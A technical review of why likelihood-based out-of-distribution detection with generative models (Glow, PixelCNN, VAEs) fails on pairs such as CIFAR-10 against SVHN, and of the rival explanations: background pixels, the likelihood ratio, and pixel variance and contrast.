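# Background pixels, image intensity and high-frequency content as confounds in out-of-distribution detection with generative models

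## How likelihood is used to spot unfamiliar images, and how it fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that differ in source or kind from a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs like the training data are called in-distribution. Most models have no built-in way to decline an input. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label an aeroplane as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. One old remedy is to train a generative model alongside the classifier to estimate how probable each input is, and to set aside inputs with low estimated probability.

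Using low likelihood to spot unfamiliar images can fail completely. Generative models often assign higher probability to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on, and much of the score depends on simple properties of the image, such as its amount of empty background, contrast and smoothness.

### The task and the density rule

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic shifts from covariate shifts. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, such as aeroplanes. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their labels, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) finds that anomaly detection, novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection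 have much in common, and that researchers often use the names interchangeably. Anomaly detection differs mainly in allowing some abnormal samples in the training set, while the others assume there are none.

The density approach dates from Bishop (1994), *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which addressed the industrial problem of showing that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error, described a quantitative way to assess novelty, and tested it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

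The modern likelihood rule fits a model $p(x)$ to the training inputs, sets a threshold using in-distribution data, and flags any input whose log-likelihood, $\log p(x)$, falls below it. Low density should mark a region where training examples were scarce, so a classifier would have learned about that region from very little data. The rule needs no labels and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which in practice nobody has in advance.

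### Three kinds of model that give a likelihood

Autoregressive models build the probability of an image one value at a time. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the PixelCNN, which scans an image row by row and, at each pixel, predicts the red, green and blue values in turn. Each prediction is a distribution over the 256 possible values, given everything scanned so far. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

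$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The log-likelihood is then an unweighted sum with one term per value, so a black pixel in a black corner has the same weight as a pixel on the edge of an object.

Normalizing flows take another route. A flow maps the image $x$ to a list of numbers $z = f(x)$ of the same length, by a function that can run backwards without loss, and training pushes $z$ towards simple random noise, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

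$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The log-density of the image equals the log-density of its code under the noise distribution, plus a correction for how much the map stretches space around that image. For example, if $f$ doubles distances near $x$ in one dimension, the probability in a small interval around $x$ spreads over an interval twice as wide around $f(x)$, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $f(x)$. Glow, the flow that appears most often in this literature, stacks many coupling layers. Each layer copies half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, which keeps the map invertible and the stretching term quick to calculate.

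A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Computing the image's exact likelihood would require summing over every possible code, which is infeasible, so a VAE gives only a lower bound on it. The bound is higher when the reconstruction is faithful and lower when the code is unusual.

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A PixelCNN gives them a true probability, while a flow gives a density, which can exceed 1, and this difference affects all comparisons between these families. To make the likelihoods comparable, researchers add uniform noise to the pixel values before they fit a density. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that, with the right amount of noise, the log-likelihood on the noisy data closely tracks the log-likelihood on the original whole numbers.

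### The test images

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed standard tests for detectors, in which the strange inputs can come from a different public dataset. Work on likelihoods follows the same pattern, and a handful of datasets recur:

- MNIST has handwritten digits, light on a black ground, at 28×28 pixels in grey.
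- Fashion-MNIST has items of clothing such as shirts, bags and sandals, in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles at 32×32 pixels.
- SVHN has colour photographs of house numbers, also at 32×32.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers shrink to fit.
- LSUN has photographs of scenes and rooms, such as bedrooms and churches, which they shrink as well.

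To a human eye no one would confuse the usual pairs. A house number looks nothing like a horse.

### Bits per dimension and AUROC

Raw log-likelihoods of images are large negative numbers that depend on image size, so papers usually report bits per dimension. This is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). It is also the average number of bits per value that a lossless compression scheme built on the model would need. A lower score means the image is more probable under the model. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible values would score 8.00, and the best model of van den Oord and colleagues reached 3.00 on CIFAR-10.

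The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe the area as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher detector score than a random negative one. Here, that means the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

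One of the best-known AUROC values in this field is about 0.09, far below 0.5. A small example shows how such a low value can arise. Ten Fashion-MNIST garments are in-distribution, ten MNIST digits are OOD, and the model ranks all twenty from least to most probable in this order: one garment, one digit, the other nine garments, the other nine digits. There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair a digit with a garment, and the detector gets a pair right when the digit is the less probable of the two. The first digit is less probable than nine garments, which gives nine correct pairs. The other digits are more probable than every garment, so they give none. The AUROC is 9/100, or 0.09.

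Flagging the least probable images fails badly here. A threshold that catches the early digit also wrongly flags one garment, and catching even one more digit requires flagging all ten garments. The scores still carry a lot of information, since flagging the *most* probable images instead gives an AUROC of 0.91. But reversing the rule is not a sensible fix, because the pattern does not hold in general.

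### The reversal of 2018

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the density rule. They trained a version of Glow small enough for one GPU on Fashion-MNIST and, separately, on CIFAR-10. They then computed the likelihood each model assigned to held-out images from its training dataset and to images from another dataset in the same format. They expected the unfamiliar images to have lower likelihoods.

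| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | one constant grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | random pixels | 15.773 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| Fashion-MNIST | all black | 0.339 |
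| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 |

The model, trained on CIFAR-10, gives SVHN house numbers a higher log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, by more than one bit per value on average. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical SVHN image gets a density some $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. If the model were used for compression, the average CIFAR-10 image would take about 1,330 bytes and the average SVHN image about 920. A few outliers do not explain this gap, since the histogram of SVHN log-likelihoods is shifted to the right of the CIFAR-10 one as a whole. The highest-scoring images in the table have no content. The model can still distinguish some inputs, since it gives random pixels a very low likelihood.

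Nalisnick and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect, but PixelCNNs and VAEs also showed it on both pairs of datasets. It also appeared when Glow was trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, and when Glow was trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, and tested on SVHN or CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glow models barely changed the result. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

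They also split the flow's log-likelihood into its two terms. The code term, $\log p_z(f(x))$, was slightly lower for SVHN, as detection requires, but the stretching term was higher by a larger amount. This suggested that the stretching term caused the reversal, so they trained a Glow whose stretching term is the same for every input. That model still gave SVHN the higher likelihood, so the stretching term alone does not explain the reversal.

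The reversal occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood, and one trained on MNIST gives Fashion-MNIST lower likelihood. The table suggests why. SVHN images take 2.057 bits per value under a model trained on SVHN and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model, so unfamiliarity adds about 0.33 bits. But when each dataset is scored by its own model, SVHN images take about 1.41 fewer bits per value than CIFAR-10 images, and the increase from unfamiliarity is too small to close that gap. With the roles swapped, the two effects add, because CIFAR-10 images take more bits to begin with and are also unfamiliar. Flipping the rule to treat high likelihood as the sign of an unfamiliar image would therefore fix detection in one direction and break it in the other.

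Other groups soon found the same thing. The 0.09 figure comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Using PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, they measured an AUROC of 0.089 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, averaged over ten training runs, and 0.095 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In both tests, their detector could catch 80% of the OOD images only by also flagging nearly every in-distribution image. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes the experiments with CIFAR-10 models as "widely replicated".

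The reversal does not always replicate, though. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) repeated the test on ten pairs of datasets with a residual flow, a more recent design without coupling layers. CIFAR-10 against SVHN was even worse than before, with an AUROC of 0.026, and the swapped pair was nearly perfect at 0.997. But for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the raw likelihood reached 0.88, so there was no reversal. Their setup differed from the 2018 one in both the model and the images, which they enlarged to 32×32 and copied into three colour channels, so it is hard to say which change mattered. Of the two textbook cases, the SVHN result may therefore be more robust than the MNIST one.

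### What makes a picture's statistics a confound

A confound is a property that affects the score but is not the difference the detector is meant to find. To act as a confound in these tests, an image statistic must affect the likelihood and differ on average between the two datasets. The detector then sorts images by that statistic, regardless of what they show.

What counts as a confound depends on what the detector is meant to find. Ren and colleagues count an input as OOD when its class is not among the training classes, so for them the object matters and the black surround of a digit is a nuisance. Someone who wanted to know whether two batches of images came from the same camera might find the surround useful. A confound can also make a detector look better than it is. The near-perfect score of 0.997 for a model trained on SVHN may depend heavily on the same property that ruins the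 score when the datasets are swapped, and nobody could tell this from that figure alone.

Researchers have argued for one culprit or another with three sorts of evidence.

Correlation is the easiest kind of evidence to get. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's log-likelihood and its share of zero-valued pixels, a measure of empty background. But simple image statistics are often correlated with each other. An image with a lot of black background also tends to be smooth and to compress well, so one high correlation is roughly what we would expect under every rival explanation.

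Some studies go further by editing images without changing what they show, then measuring how the likelihood changes. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Kim and Yoon instead added faint random noise to SVHN images. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, or roughly two and a half grey levels out of 256, raised Glow's AUROC from near the bottom of its range to near 1. The images still showed the same house numbers. These results are good evidence that what an image shows is not driving the ranking. They are weaker evidence for any particular statistic, because an edit rarely changes only one. Greying an image, for example, lowers its contrast but also flattens every edge and shortens the compressed file.

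The last sort of evidence is that a correction works. If removing the influence of background, for example, corrects the ranking, then background presumably caused the error. Ren and colleagues reason this way from their likelihood ratio, which subtracts the score of a second model and raises the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.091 to 0.996. This inference is not very safe, since a correction can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it.

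Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to every test image and then computes the image's likelihood under the flow. A separate network, pretrained on a large photograph collection, measures how closely each image resembles the training set, and images that resemble it less get more noise. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rises to 0.992. A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise reaches 0.994, and the resemblance measure alone, without the flow, reaches 0.995. Kim and Yoon take the noise-only result as a sign that entropy, roughly how varied and unpredictable the data are, governs the likelihood, and the result is consistent with that. But it is weak evidence that the flow can now detect SVHN's house numbers, because the separate network has already distinguished them from the training images.

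### The rival accounts

Nobody in this debate disputes that the likelihood follows something other than the content of the picture. They disagree about what.

Ren and colleagues attribute the failure to background pixels, which are easy to predict and far outnumber the pixels of the object. Nalisnick and colleagues point to the spread of pixel values, and conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. Serrà and colleagues (2019) argue that likelihood mostly tracks an image's complexity, which they measure by the size of the compressed file. Other work looks at fine detail, and suggests that these models mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same from one set of photographs to the next. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios, ensemble scores, complexity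 corrections and "likelihood regret" among the responses to what it calls the likelihood paradox.

Li and colleagues take a more radical view, treating all these statistics as symptoms of a more basic problem. They argue that $p(x)$ is the wrong quantity to use, because an input can be quite probable under the training distribution and even more probable under another. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) states that the best possible score for telling two sources apart is the ratio of their densities, $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$. A model trained only on in-distribution data can provide the denominator but not the numerator, however good it becomes.

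## Background pixels as the cause, and the likelihood ratio as the remedy

Ren and colleagues arrived at the background explanation while trying to flag DNA from kinds of bacteria absent from a classifier's training data. They found that the likelihood of a DNA sequence depended heavily on the share of its letters that are G or C, and that empty background had a similar effect in images. Their likelihood ratio corrects for such features with a second model, the background model, which is meant to capture only them.

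### An image as background plus object

Ren and colleagues assume that every input has a background component, which follows statistics common to the whole population, and a semantic component, which follows patterns specific to the training data. In an image, these are the surroundings and the object. In a text, they would be very common words, such as "the", and the words that carry the meaning.

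More formally, each of the $D$ values in an input $x$ has a hidden label, B for background or S for semantic. Write $x_B$ for all the values labelled B and $x_S$ for the rest. If the two parts arise independently, then

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S), \qquad \log p(x) = \log p(x_B) + \log p(x_S).$$

Only the semantic term is relevant to whether the object belongs to a familiar class. The density rule uses the sum of the semantic and background terms, so an image of an unfamiliar object with a lot of easily predicted background can score higher than an image of a familiar object with less of it.

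### The evidence from Fashion-MNIST

Most of the evidence comes from PixelCNN++ models trained on Fashion-MNIST, which assign 2.92 bits per dimension to garments and only 1.64 to MNIST digits. The share of zero-valued pixels in an image has a 0.85 correlation with its log-likelihood, so a straight-line fit on that share accounts for about 72% of the variance in log-likelihood. The images with the highest likelihoods are mostly sandals among the garments and 1s among the digits, both of which leave a large part of the frame black.

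A correlation across whole images cannot show which pixels produce the score, so Ren and colleagues also drew heat maps. For 16 random test images from each dataset, they shaded every pixel by its log-probability given the pixels before it. Background pixels have higher values than the pixels of the garment or digit. In a blog post about the work, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019) call this unsurprising in hindsight. The background is mostly zeros, and MNIST images have more of it.

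Most of an image's negative log-likelihood comes from the object, although both texts describe the likelihood as "dominated" by background. A perfectly predicted pixel adds zero to the log-likelihood, and every other pixel lowers it. Images with more background therefore score higher, because background pixels lower the total only slightly. The score depends roughly on how many pixels are hard to predict. On Fashion-MNIST, these are nearly the same pixels as those outside the background, so the heat maps cannot show whether it matters that a pixel is background or only that it is easy to predict.

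### The likelihood ratio, step by step

Let $p_\theta$ be the model trained on the in-distribution data and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. The likelihood ratio score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

and a low score marks an input as OOD. Splitting each log-likelihood into its background and semantic parts gives

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \big[\log p_\theta(x_B) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\big] + \big[\log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)\big].$$

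Ren and colleagues now assume that both models fit the background equally well. The first bracket is then close to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S).$$

The likelihood-ratio method also assumes that the trained model is more sharply peaked than the background model on semantic content, because its training images contained intact objects. The remaining difference should then be large and positive for a familiar object, and near zero or negative for an unfamiliar one, where the trained model has no such advantage.

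In an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++, the log-likelihood is already a sum over pixels, so the approximation becomes

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) \approx \sum_{d:\, x_d \in x_S} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})}.$$

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ren and colleagues' paper asked how the method identifies the semantic pixels of a test image. It does not identify them, and in practice the sum runs over every pixel. The method therefore depends on the background terms cancelling, which assumes that the two models fit the background equally well.

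An invented example with 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST image, shows the intended effect. Log-probabilities are in nats (natural-log units).

| | Garment | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Background pixels | 390 | 630 |
| Object pixels | 394 | 154 |
| Either model, per background pixel | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Trained model, per object pixel | −3 | −4 |
| Background model, per object pixel | −4 | −4 |
| Log-likelihood, trained model | −1,201.5 | −647.5 |
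| Log-likelihood, background model | −1,595.5 | −647.5 |
| Likelihood ratio score | 394 | 0 |

The digit has a much higher likelihood than the garment, although each of its stroke pixels is less probable than a pixel of the garment, because it has so few stroke pixels. With the garment's 394 object pixels, the digit would have scored −1,595.5, which is lower than the garment's score. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood removes the digit's advantage, leaving the garment with one nat per object pixel and the digit with zero.

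### How to make a background model

The background model has the same architecture as the trained model but learns from corrupted copies of the same images. The corruption imitates genetic mutation by replacing each pixel, independently with probability $\mu$, with a random draw from the 256 possible values. This affects about 78 of the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image at $\mu = 0.1$, and about 235 at $\mu = 0.3$. The right amount of noise should break up the objects but preserve the general statistics. With too little noise, the two models are almost the same and their difference carries hardly any information.

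Ren and colleagues can also add $L_2$ regularisation, a penalty that raises the training loss in proportion to the squared size of the background model's weights. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets its strength. Like the noise, the penalty limits how much specific detail the model can memorise.

The training data alone do not determine $\mu$ and $\lambda$, so Ren and colleagues chose them using validation sets of other OOD images. They used NotMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces, for the Fashion-MNIST models, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-10 models. They tried $\mu$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with $\lambda$ values of 0, 10 and 100, and kept the combination with the best validation AUROC. They did not use MNIST or SVHN to make the choice. They report that $\mu$ values from 0.1 to 0.2 work well for most of their experiments, but most Fashion-MNIST runs did best with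 $\mu = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 100$.

For users who have no OOD images, they propose using training images with 2% of their pixels randomised as the OOD validation set. Tuning on this set gave $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, with an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. They conclude that the settings are easy to tune.

Their own validation figures make that hard to accept. In the run they show, six of the nine combinations scored below 0.5 on NotMNIST, and the best reached only 0.798. The combination that the substitute method picked scored 0.414 on NotMNIST's letters and later 0.958 on digits. So the same noise and penalty can give a ratio that detects digits very well but does slightly worse than chance on letters. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted the conclusion because the real and simulated validation data suggested different ranges for the penalty, and asked whether to drop the penalty when no real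 OOD data are available.

Ren and colleagues put the running time with the second model at twice that of a single generative model. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists the need for a separate background model as a drawback of ratio methods, because building one is not always straightforward and adds computation.

### The original image results

The table gives mean AUROCs over ten training runs, except for the ensemble, where Ren and colleagues resampled from thirty.

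| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Likelihood ratio, noise only | 0.973 | 0.931 |
| Likelihood ratio, noise and weight penalty | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 |
| Classifier trained to separate clean from noised images | 0.455 | 0.508 |

With the likelihood ratio, a threshold that catches 80% of the MNIST digits wrongly flags about 0.1% of the Fashion-MNIST garments, compared with nearly all of them with the likelihood alone. As in the worked example, the digits' scores cluster around zero and the garments' scores are mostly positive.

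The CIFAR-10 result is less certain because its AUROC of 0.930 has a standard error of 0.042, so individual runs must have differed considerably. The weight penalty made no difference. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers did slightly better on this pair, although they need class labels and the ratio does not. The Fashion-MNIST result also depends somewhat on details unrelated to background. When Ren and colleagues rescaled the input pixel values to between −1 and 1 and trained for longer, the AUROC fell to 0.936.

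In their heat maps of the ratio, the large values fall on the garments and digits instead of the background. Among the garments, typical shirts and bags have the highest ratios, and rare patterns such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes have the lowest. This fits the claim that the ratio measures how well an object matches the training classes.

Part of the success on MNIST could also come from reversing the old confound, so that a lot of empty background now counts against an image. A ratio that adds up gains over object pixels favours large, solid objects such as shirts and bags over thin ones such as digits. In the worked example, the garment's ratio of 394 is its number of object pixels multiplied by one nat. If the trained model had the same one-nat advantage on the digit's strokes, the digit would still score only 154. The striped dresses suggest that size is not the only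 factor, since a dress also fills much of the frame.

### Whether background and object come apart

The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about semantic pixels also questioned the independence of the two parts. If something darkens a whole photograph, the surroundings and the object change together, and the probability of one depends on the other. The objection is correct, but it does less damage to PixelCNN++ than it might seem to. Its per-pixel terms exist whether or not the pixels are independent, and anyone may sort them into two groups. The derivation then needs only that the background terms match between the two models. A model without such terms has to rely on the factorisation itself. (Glow is one, and Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, found the ratio weak there.)

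The definition of background is a bigger difficulty. "Pixels equal to zero" is a good definition for light shapes on black, and the correlation of 0.85 uses it. Photographs have no such marker, and Ren and colleagues offer no equivalent measurement for CIFAR-10. In their heat maps, background pixels appear to raise the likelihood of some images, but they chose the images with the highest likelihoods, so the maps cannot be used to judge how common the effect is. It is also unclear what would count as background in an SVHN image, since the wall behind a house number and the inside of a painted digit are both often smooth. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, raise the same worry, that a division into background and semantic parts may not suit every kind of image.

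Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) still rely on the idea that unfamiliar photographs share their backgrounds with familiar ones. In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they train a classifier to respond weakly to background regions of its own training images, using those regions as a stand-in for OOD data. They find the regions through the classifier's local features, whereas Ren and colleagues define background as whatever two generative models predict equally well. The two definitions may pick out different parts of a photograph, so the success of one only loosely supports the other.

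### What the noise removes

The background model has to capture the background but not the objects. Random pixel replacement does not obviously achieve this. At a replacement rate of 0.3, only about 4% of 3×3 patches are left untouched, and at 0.1 about 39% are. The noise therefore disrupts the relations between neighbouring pixels in the background as much as in the object. A shirt with 30% of its pixels replaced is still easy to recognise, so if anything the noise damages fine texture more than the object's shape.

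It also means that the two models cannot fit the background equally well. At a rate of 0.3, a black background pixel stays black in only about 70% of the noised copies, and the pixels that change cannot be predicted from their neighbours. A well-fitted background model must therefore give black a probability of about 0.70, so each black pixel lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.35 nats instead of the 0.05 in the worked example. The difference of 0.30 nats per pixel does not cancel, and it adds 117 to the garment's ratio and 189 to the digit's, for totals of 511 and 189. The garment still scores higher, but the black background again raises the digit's score more than the garment's.

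Ren and colleagues found that the digits' ratios clustered around zero, so something in their models must offset a leak of this size. The strokes may do so, because a model trained on noisy images assigns some probability to unexpected pixel values and may well give an unfamiliar stroke a higher probability than the model trained on clean garments does.

Others have criticised the noise on more general grounds. Zhang and colleagues write that it "lacks principled explanation", and replace the background model with one that predicts each pixel only from its near neighbours. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, 2020) consider noised training images less representative of images in general than a large and varied collection of photographs, and train their second model on such a collection. They also point out that Ren and colleagues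 tested colour images on only one pair of datasets, and that harder cases need further assessment. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, 2019) object that Ren and colleagues' method has two settings to tune and requires both models to capture the background equally well. They replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor.

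The last row of the results table raises a more basic problem. If a classifier learns perfectly to tell clean garments from noised ones, with equal numbers of each, its log-odds equal the log of the density of clean images divided by the density of noised images. The likelihood ratio estimates the same quantity. Yet the ratio of two PixelCNN++ models reached 0.994 on MNIST, while the classifier reached 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison is not exact, because Ren and colleagues tuned the classifier with noise rates of at most 0.1, but the gap is very large. It probably has to do with the training data. Both methods were trained only on garments, clean or noised, so they could agree closely on those and still differ completely on digits.

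Ren and colleagues similarly say that features good for spotting noise may not generalise to other OOD inputs. The same caution applies to their own score, because its success on digits depends on how a pair of PixelCNN++ models behaves on images unlike any in either training set, and the derivation does not cover that behaviour.

### When subtracting a second model helps

*Resultant* (2024) gives a simple condition for the ratio to improve on the likelihood. Measure a score by the gap between its average on in-distribution data and its average on OOD data, where a larger gap is better. Moving from the likelihood to the ratio changes the gap by

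$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ood}}\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{id}}\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)\big].$$

This is positive only if the background model also shows the reversal, giving OOD data the higher average likelihood. In the worked example, the background model scores the digit 948 nats above the garment and the trained model scores it 554 above, so the subtraction leaves the garment ahead by 394. Any second model with a strong enough reversal would help, whether background pixels or some other statistic caused it. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021), for instance, explains the gain by the entropy of the incoming data, which cancels on average when one log-likelihood is subtracted from another.

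The condition also implies that the ratio can worsen detection where there was no reversal. In Cai and Li's tests with PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.785 on LSUN scenes, where the plain likelihood already worked. It reached 0.949 on SVHN, close to the original result, but only 0.092 on MNIST digits. The MNIST result fits poorly with the background account, because cancelling the background should help most with a digit on a black ground. The leak from noised background pixels is one possible reason.

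In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled test. They trained a VAE and a noise-based background model on CIFAR-10, used CelebA faces as the OOD data, and varied only the brightness of the faces. The likelihood ratio's AUROC rose from 0.010 at a fifth of normal brightness to 0.333 at normal brightness and 0.870 at 1.8 times normal.

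## Brightness and contrast as the cause, and corrections for them

Brightening or darkening the CelebA images moved the likelihood ratio's AUROC across most of its range, even though the faces and the share of background around them stayed the same. Two lines of work attribute the problem to the pixel values themselves. One began with flows and the spread of pixel values across a whole dataset, and the other began with VAEs and the brightness and contrast of individual images.

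### The variance argument for flows

Nalisnick and colleagues asked when images from another source would score higher on average than the training images. Write $p^*$ for the training distribution, $q$ for the other source and $p(x)$ for the trained model. The reversal occurs when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] > 0.$$

This difference is hard to analyse directly, so they replaced $\log p$ with a quadratic around one image $x_0$:

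$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^{\top}(x - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_0)^{\top} H (x - x_0).$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the log-likelihood at $x_0$, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply it curves. The constant cancels in the difference. If both sources have $x_0$ as their mean image, the slope term also averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big],$$

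where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two sources. The gap is therefore curvature times the difference in variance. Near a peak the log-likelihood curves downwards, so a source with less variance strays less from the peak and loses less.

A one-dimensional standard Gaussian shows how data with lower variance can score higher than the data a model fits. Its log-density is a constant minus $x^2/2$. The subtracted term averages 0.5 nats for data with variance 1, which the model fits perfectly, and 0.125 nats for data with the same mean and variance 0.25. The lower-variance data therefore score 0.375 nats higher on average. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were modelled this way, the difference would total 1,152 nats.

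To get the curvature of a real flow, Nalisnick and colleagues used the constant-volume Glow, whose stretching term is the same for every input and so has no curvature. They also treated the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores correlations between pixels. The gap then becomes a sum over the three colour channels,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,(V_{\text{SVHN},c} - V_{\text{CIFAR},c}),$$

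where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the code distribution, $\alpha_c$ depends on the flow's weights, and $V$ is the variance of a channel across images, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions.

| Colour channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN minus CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 61.9 | −12.3 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 59.2 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 68.1 | −14.5 |

Inserting these figures gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big).$$

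Squares cannot be negative, so SVHN must score higher for any weights, except in degenerate cases. This fits the earlier observation that neither averaging five models nor stopping training early would help. SVHN would still score higher if the Gaussian code distribution were replaced with a Laplace or logistic one.

The formula also no longer depends on the training set. A constant-volume Glow trained on SVHN should therefore also score SVHN above CIFAR-10, which is correct in that case, so the argument explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. The same prediction would follow for a flow with random weights, though, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of the argument.

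### "Sits inside of", and the graying experiment

The claim that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as a tighter cloud around roughly the same centre, can be extended to ImageNet, which has the highest variance of the colour datasets compared. A flow trained on ImageNet should then assign higher likelihoods to both SVHN and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet, with the highest for SVHN, as it does.

The graying experiment tested the idea by moving pixel values towards mid-gray, which shrinks their variance. This raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because those images showed only familiar objects, yet the grayed copies scored higher than the originals. However, Nalisnick and colleagues did not assign values to $\alpha_c$ and $\sigma$, so their calculation predicts which dataset scores higher but not by how much.

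### Where the approximation may fail

Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. It covers only constant-volume flows, but the best-known results come from a Glow model that is not constant-volume. The approximation is also quadratic, so it is accurate only close to $x_0$, and real photographs lie far from their average image.

The means are also only approximately equal. At any given pixel, the difference between the SVHN and CIFAR-10 means is less than 38 grey levels, which they regard as close enough. An offset of 38 levels is about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it would add its square, 0.022, to SVHN's average squared distance from the CIFAR-10 mean. The variance difference in the first channel is only about 0.012 per pixel. Most offsets are presumably much smaller, but at the worst pixels the squared offset they neglected could be larger than the variance difference they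 kept.

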